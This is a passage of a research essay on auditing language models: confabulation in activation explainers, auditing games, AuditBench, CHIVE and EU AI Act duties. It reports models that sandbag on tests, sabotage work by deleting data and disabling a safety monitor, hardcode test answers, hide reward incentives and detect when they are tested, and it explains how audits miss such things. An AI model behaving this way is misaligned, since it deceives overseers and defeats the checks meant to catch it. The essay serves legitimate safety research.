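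The geometry explains why the false claim costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. Perpendicular errors combine roughly as the sides of a right triangle do:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim, which leaves the wording nearly unchanged, therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees to the error. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds far more, 1.78 degrees on average.

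*Train the Model, Not the Reader* found a similar pattern in 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model. When the experimenters reversed claims one at a time, the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when they masked the content words, which suggests that it relied on the general meaning. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time.

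Both experiments tested claims about text the model had read, and a human auditor could settle the trademark or copyright question by reading the conversation. The experiments don't establish how well reconstruction separates true from false claims about a model's intentions. It might do better with those, but nobody has shown that it does. Denamganaï studied a single autoencoder and altered its descriptions instead of collecting false claims it had generated.

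### Corroboration from other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supplement reconstruction by using descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways, with some success.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model began to write in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This hint would have helped an auditor even if many other details in the descriptions were wrong.

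In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and was relying on it. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited descriptions to intervene on the model. Claude was writing a couplet and apparently planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. The intervention worked only about half the time. When it did, Claude tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house".

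A similar intervention used a prompt that implied a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. An intervention based on changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The edit didn't include the word "odd", so this is better evidence than the couplet that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

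Šekrst and Geld accept that these interventions show a causal connection. They point out that the altered state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since all three might respond to the intervention in the same way.

The same disagreement arises over whether models detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a destructive coding test and on 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In the destructive coding test, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The signs became less common when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and increased or decreased as expected when they altered Claude's activations directly.

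Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but that the state might represent artificial wording or a familiar format instead of a belief about being tested. They also argue that the advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can search training data for the cause of a language switch, but if they suspect a hidden goal in an ordinary model, they have no known truth to compare the description with.

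They recommend that reports separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what it does, and treat the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. They also recommend stating how often the verbalizer is wrong about claims that readers can check, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims they can't.

This arrangement would change a report's form and give auditors new information, since they could see which claims had passed a test. It would help less with ruling something out, because a description may also omit what the auditor is looking for. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in Claude's own words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions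 of tokens next to Claude's remarks about being tested didn't mention it.

### Longer training and attempts at repair

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in descriptions stayed roughly flat as training went on. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that the rate rose. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, one might expect longer training to lower the rate.

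Lek and colleagues used three separate judges to evaluate the descriptions. One tested usefulness by answering questions about the original text or the model's behaviour from the description alone. Another checked each claim in the description against the text, and a third looked for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing. During training, the descriptions became better at distinguishing closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", but unsupported claims also became more common.

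The four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination. Lek and colleagues found that a judge given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, yet more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Some of those claims may still have been true of the model, because a correct claim about what it planned to write next might have no support in what it had read so far.

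Lek and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, in which claims became less plausible during training. Autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy even though their explanations differed in plausibility. An auditor could therefore receive two rather different accounts of the same activation and be unable to tell from the reconstruction scores which was better.

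More training can also make the descriptions less useful for particular tasks. In the audit of the model with reward-model biases, references to those biases generally became more common during training, but they spiked around the halfway point, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain. The researchers also adapted verbalizers to answer direct questions about activations, such as whether a model knows it is being tested. Some verbalizers did better after the warm start alone than after further training.

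Flow-NLA, the repair that Lek and colleagues propose, changes the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, which is also the average of all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for providing it.

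In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can infer from the word "horizontal" that the original points right. Training therefore rewards the verbalizer for narrowing the set of possible activations, even when their average stays the same.

| Target model | Training method | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing faults per description |
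|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims and writing faults while classification accuracy stayed about the same. An auditor may care more about predicting whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, and Flow-NLA did not consistently help with that. Scores on that task rose for Gemma but fell slightly for Qwen and by four points for Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues note that the new reward doesn't guarantee truth.

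*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes a more drastic repair: changing the model that the auditor wants to understand. The paper's first experiments used short synthetic texts whose facts the experimenters knew. Standard autoencoders developed private codes in all five runs, so the reconstructor relied on false wording as a signal. This result contrasts with the paraphrase tests on larger models. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer relied little on the coded wording but still relied on true claims.

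The proposed method, RECAP, trains the target model to store chosen facts in its activations so that a simple linear formula can extract them. On the synthetic texts, new verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The target model became very slightly worse at predicting text.

RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly 44% to 46% of the time, compared with near zero without RECAP. An auditor could still check the verbalizer's claims with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly. The probe scored a true claim higher than a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored the true claim higher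 95% of the time. Without RECAP, that rate fell to 51%, almost chance.

The probe makes some claims easy to check, but only claims about content that the developer chose before training. That might help an auditor rule out a behaviour the developer anticipated. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has thought of would still depend on it appearing in the verbalizer's output.

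## What happens when auditors use explanations

An auditor may receive a true, readable explanation of a model and still miss the model's flaws. Researchers use auditing games to study how often this happens. In these games, one group prepares models with hidden behaviours, and another group tries to find those behaviours without knowing what they are. The first group knows the right answers, so it can score the results clearly. But the games rarely isolate the effect of an explanation's form, because auditors with a better tool usually have more evidence too.

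### Two games with human auditors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, as did the one that agents later audited with natural language autoencoders. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data worked out the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not.

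The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and the training data. As in that later audit, a list of the model's odd habits would not have been enough. Anthropic reports that methods from the game informed its later audits of production models. But the game provides little evidence about how the form of an explanation affects its usefulness, because the fourth team lacked the information itself as well as a convenient way to read it.

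Auditors did much worse in another game that year. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during a test. A "red team" supplied five models and their test results. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored lower on some tests than they could have, and the other three were harmless. A "blue team" of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

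To win, the blue team needed at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% for any harmless model. It also had to support every accusation, even a correct one, with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and transcripts of the tests, and could try any prompts it liked. It also had "deception probes", which score activations for signs of dishonesty, and a weaker model, known to be harmless, for comparison. The team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three harmless models and reported that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

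The probes had pointed to Cedar. They gave it high deception scores on many tests and at two layers, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. But a probe produces a score without a reason, and the team couldn't be sure what its probes had learned to detect. The probes also responded to harmless quirks in other models, such as double negatives. Taylor and colleagues think that a closer look at which words set off the probes could have given the team more confidence in some of them, though not indisputable evidence. The team could have obtained those word-by-word scores, so the closer look would mainly have changed the form of its evidence, and nobody has tested whether that would have changed the verdict.

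Some very readable explanations misled the team. An AI agent that analysed transcripts from Baobab, a harmless model, noted its 49.9% accuracy on one test and suggested that Baobab had aimed for almost exactly 50% to look neither weak nor strong. Another harmless model, Yew, was the comparison model made to look larger. The team expected more of a larger model, so they found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious.

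In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct answer from a test, then checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. This evidence was easier to interpret than a probe score, because a model is unlikely to learn a whole subject from one example. The team still ended up judging only two of the five models correctly, partly because harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a test of science questions.

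The other reason was lack of time. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team never tried the training method on them. Even so, the team's confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score on the exercises by about 35 points.

The AI Security Institute's project summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, explains why the training method is better at removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a correct example restored full performance in every sandbagger, whether or not the auditors knew which models were sandbagging. But auditors still want to detect sandbagging, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

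### Evidence that disappears in an average

A later audit comes closer to comparing forms of explanation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and made no special effort to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, scored and summarised each one, and wrote an overall report on each model. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

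The researcher identified all five models correctly. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The researcher found most of the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Some arithmetic shows how an average can hide this. Suppose 10 out of 2,100 conversations score 9 for misbehaviour when they would otherwise have scored 3. The average rises by only

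10 × (9 − 3) / 2,100 ≈ 0.03

A list sorted by score would put those ten conversations at or near the top. The agent's overall report contained less information than the list the researcher used, because averaging the scores discards most of their information. Sorting adds no information, but the researcher could not have managed with an unsorted list, since two hours allows less than four seconds for each of 2,100 conversations.

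This is good evidence that sorting made the audit practical, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. No second auditor worked from an unsorted pile, and the researcher differed from the agent in experience as well as in what he read. The models were also unusual, since even the harmless ones misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that the average scores would easily have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones.

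### AuditBench

Auditing games with human teams are expensive and hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, introduced an investigator agent that could attempt the challenge Anthropic had given its human teams. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. AuditBench applies the same idea to many more models and tools.

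Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They ran 896 audits with each tool and counted an audit as a success if a language model judged that any of the auditing agent's ten guesses captured the hidden behaviour.

Several of the tools change how the agent can question the target. With text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. With user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. The agent could use these tools directly or in "scaffolded" versions, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns every result.

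| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers from a target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or alter the target's activations did worse than the scaffolded ones. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, were among the better ones and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

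The results also depended heavily on how the target model had learned its behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of one group of models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and resisted questioning more strongly, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat. An organisation that tested its tools only on the easier group would greatly overestimate how well they work.

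The plain and scaffolded versions of a tool use the same underlying method, but the scaffolded versions collected far more evidence. When agents had to operate text completion themselves, they never used it in two-thirds of the audits. The 22.5-point gain over chat therefore doesn't show that presenting the same evidence differently helped agents understand it better.

To test the effect of form, an experimenter could save everything the scaffolded tool returned in one set of audits and give it to two new groups of agents, in random order for one group and grouped by topic for the other. Either neither group could collect more evidence, or both could collect equal amounts. If a program grouped the results using only the saved text, any difference in success would come from form.

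### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can reveal a behaviour in standalone tests but still not help an agent that uses it in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents under-use good tools. They often ignored text completion, and they used prefilling badly, starting the target's answer with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviours in the document-trained models, but agents given plain text completion succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time.

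Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read summaries of test conversations asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas they had found there, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never considered. The summaries did help with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 audits, agents with summaries caught the model that defers to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 for agents with only chat. But they caught the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for agents with only chat.

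Steering the target towards honesty distracted the agents in a different way. The target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agents investigated them.

The third cause is that agents may have relevant evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis from it. This is most closely related to grasp. The cases Sheshadri and colleagues describe differ in what evidence the agent had.

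### When a clue is enough

One AuditBench model opposes AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. In one version of this model, agents that could only chat with it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, and agents given labels from a sparse autoencoder found it in 8 of 16. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. Agents then asked the model about AI policy until they noticed that it was sceptical of regulation only when the regulation concerned AI.

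Two equally good methods would differ this much by chance in about 1.5% of such comparisons. AuditBench has 672 pairings of a model with an extra tool, so a few gaps like this could be luck. The agents' questions followed from the labels, which is better evidence that the labels helped. But the labels also added content that the other agents lacked. Activation oracles did even better on the same model, with 14 successes out of 16, and two of the scaffolded tools had 15.

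Another model cheats on programming problems that have no solution by hardcoding the expected answers to the test cases and presenting the program as a real solution. The sparse autoencoder again produced a relevant label, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But this time the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

The difference may come from what an auditor would naturally do next. An auditor who reads a label about AI regulation will ask the model about AI regulation, and the answers will reveal its bias. If the label is about programming problems, the auditor will ask for help with one, but the model cheats only when the problem is impossible. The label didn't mention that condition, so the agent had to think of it to design a useful test. A better layout could hardly have supplied the condition, but a suggested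 test might have.

The agents that mistook one model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy are a clearer case of failing to understand an explanation, because their summaries had described the behaviour outright. Cheerfulness and flattery may look alike in any single reply, but the change over time distinguishes them. A summary that set the model's first and last replies side by side might have made the change harder to miss, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not try other ways of arranging the summaries.

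In terms of Hills's list of abilities, the agents in both cases had trouble reasoning from a result back to its cause.

### Predicting the effect of a changed input

AuditBench scores the final result of an audit, so a failure could come from the tool or from the agent's questions or interpretation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tests more narrowly whether an explanation helps a reader predict how a model would respond to a changed input.

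In one example, Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, was given a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. When the researchers changed only the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The names had caused the mistake, and a good explanation of it should let a reader predict that changing them would help.

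Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system to find and investigate thousands of such cases. A language model looks for surprising behaviour in a target model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to see what the behaviour depends on. Each experiment is turned into a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was no more than 15 points.

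Another model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also consult an interpretability tool up to five times, but they can't run the edit themselves. Karvonen and colleagues scored them by

AUROC = P(a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false claim)

with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

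| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's performance, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. Letting Opus consult the tools more often didn't help, nor did having another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better prompts and settings.

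The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma had to choose a function for a question about streamers and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated function's default setting. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity and expected that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had noticed where the name appeared and answered correctly.

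The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. Rewriting the descriptions more clearly won't add the connection if their content lacks it.

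The same kinds of tools helped in other audits, which seems to conflict with this result. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a behaviour implanted by narrow training often shows up in the activations as a topic the prompt never mentioned, which gives an auditor something to notice. In their own test, the causes were ordinary features of the prompt, so nothing stood out.

The result has limits. Anyone who could run these edits would not need a tool to predict their effects, and Karvonen and colleagues treat the test as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested influenced a model. They also excluded tools that intervene on activations, because those could come close to running the experiment. Such tools might do better than the three they tested.

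### The same explanation for different readers

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each of the five predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanation. The explanations made the weakest models' predictions more accurate and the strongest models' predictions less accurate. The explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, and the strongest models could already predict well from the conversation alone.

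All five readers had the same text, so the difference must come from the readers. A single figure for an explanation's usefulness can therefore be misleading unless it comes with a description of the reader. The experiment also counts against the assumption that explanations fail only because readers aren't capable enough, since the more capable readers lost accuracy.

The result bears on whether an AI auditor can substitute for a human one. If the purpose is only to find a behaviour, such as sabotage, it may not matter that an agent reads differently from a person, because people can check any reproducible example the agent reports. But if an organisation uses agents to choose a report format for people, agents and people have to benefit from the same formats.

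There is little evidence that what helps an AI agent also helps a person. Frey and Ethayarajh's product listings became more informative for AI agents but hardly changed for people. In the January 2026 audit, the person succeeded where the agent's own overall reports failed. Even AI models differ from one another, as the harm to Gemini shows, although each predictor chose which activations to look at and so may have read different descriptions. None of these studies tested the question directly by giving people and agents the same explanation in the same two forms.

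Agents could still reduce the number of human audits needed to test formats. By the formula used earlier for the egg experiment, an experimenter needs about 390 audits per format to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points when about half the audits succeed. Testing ten formats would take 3,900 human audits, but only 780 if agents first narrowed the ten down to two. This screening helps only if the formats that suit agents also tend to suit people, so the human tests should include a format that worked poorly for agents as a check.

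### Will stronger agents close the gap?

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the difference between plain and scaffolded tools may shrink as agents improve. This is plausible where the difference comes from agents under-using the tools. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger agent might write varied prompts without being told to, or think of trying an impossible programming problem.

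A stronger agent may not be able to make up for content that a tool leaves out. The predictors in the CHIVE experiment were much more capable than Haiku 4.5, yet they gained nothing from descriptions that omitted the cause. A capable reader can infer some of what is missing, but the streamer case shows that inference can also produce a neat but false story.

Uplift can also fall as agents get better. Suppose a stronger agent succeeds in 60% of audits with chat alone and 75% with scaffolded text completion. Both rates would be well above AuditBench's, but the uplift would fall from 22.5 points to 15. An organisation that tracked only uplift might wrongly conclude that the tool had got worse.

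Researchers also disagree about what stronger agents will need. Sheshadri and colleagues think the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues think the hard part is often telling which hypothesis is right. They took four cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to explain puzzling behaviour, including Claude's switches into Russian, and asked two earlier Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In each case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

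The two views are compatible because they concern different tasks. An agent that already knows a model answers in Russian can list a few likely causes, but an agent that doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is, has far more possibilities to consider. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be valuable for suggesting hypotheses in such searches. As agents get better at guessing causes, explanations that help them choose between guesses will probably become more useful than explanations that suggest new ones.

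### What each task needs from form

When auditors are searching for an unknown behaviour, a report should be laid out so that rare and extreme cases stand out. In the sabotage audit, sorting made these cases easier to notice and averaging hid them. False leads are tolerable if auditors can drop them quickly, but a report is dangerous if it absorbs auditors so much that they stop exploring, as happened to the agents that read summaries of test conversations. It might help to let auditors question the model before they see anyone else's account of it. This would change only the order of their work, and it would be easy to test.

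To rule out a behaviour, auditors need to see what nobody has examined. The blue team became less suspicious of Oak although it had not tried its best method on the one set of exercises that mattered. A grid with a row for each test and a column for each model, left blank wherever the team had not yet tried the method, would have made the omission obvious. The team already knew which checks it had run, so the grid would have added no new information. It would not have given the team more time either, but it might have kept the team from being reassured by a missing result.

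Predictors in the CHIVE experiment also tended to assume that if an explanation didn't mention something, it didn't matter. When natural language autoencoder descriptions changed Opus's answer, more than 80% of the changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did have an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the overall score. They would not cancel out in an audit meant to rule out a dangerous behaviour, because wrongly clearing a model is usually worse than investigating it unnecessarily.

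An audit report has to be useful to people who didn't take part in the audit. Under the rules of the sandbagging game, a referee scored how legible the evidence was. A probe score might be enough to guide an auditor's next experiment but not to persuade a board to stop a release. The conversations in the sabotage audit were better suited to reporting, because anyone who reads one can see the model disable a safety monitor it was supposed to repair. A report on a rare behaviour should include examples like these along with its averages, and state how the auditors selected the examples.

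### Complete, comprehensible and open to interpretation

The European Union's AI Act treats some of these properties as separate legal duties. Article 13 requires the instructions for a "high-risk" AI system to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the organisations that use the system. A manual that contained every relevant fact in an unreadable order would not comply, and neither would a clear one that left out a known limitation. Conciseness can be hard to reconcile with completeness.

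Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This is close to an ability account of understanding, since the requirement concerns what overseers can do, and giving them a complete document would not be enough to meet it. Because the article requires oversight by natural persons, an AI auditor's understanding of the output can't replace theirs.

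These duties cover systems used for purposes such as hiring, and the people who provide, deploy and oversee them. They don't set a standard for audits of language models in general, or require anyone to explain a network's internal computation. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.
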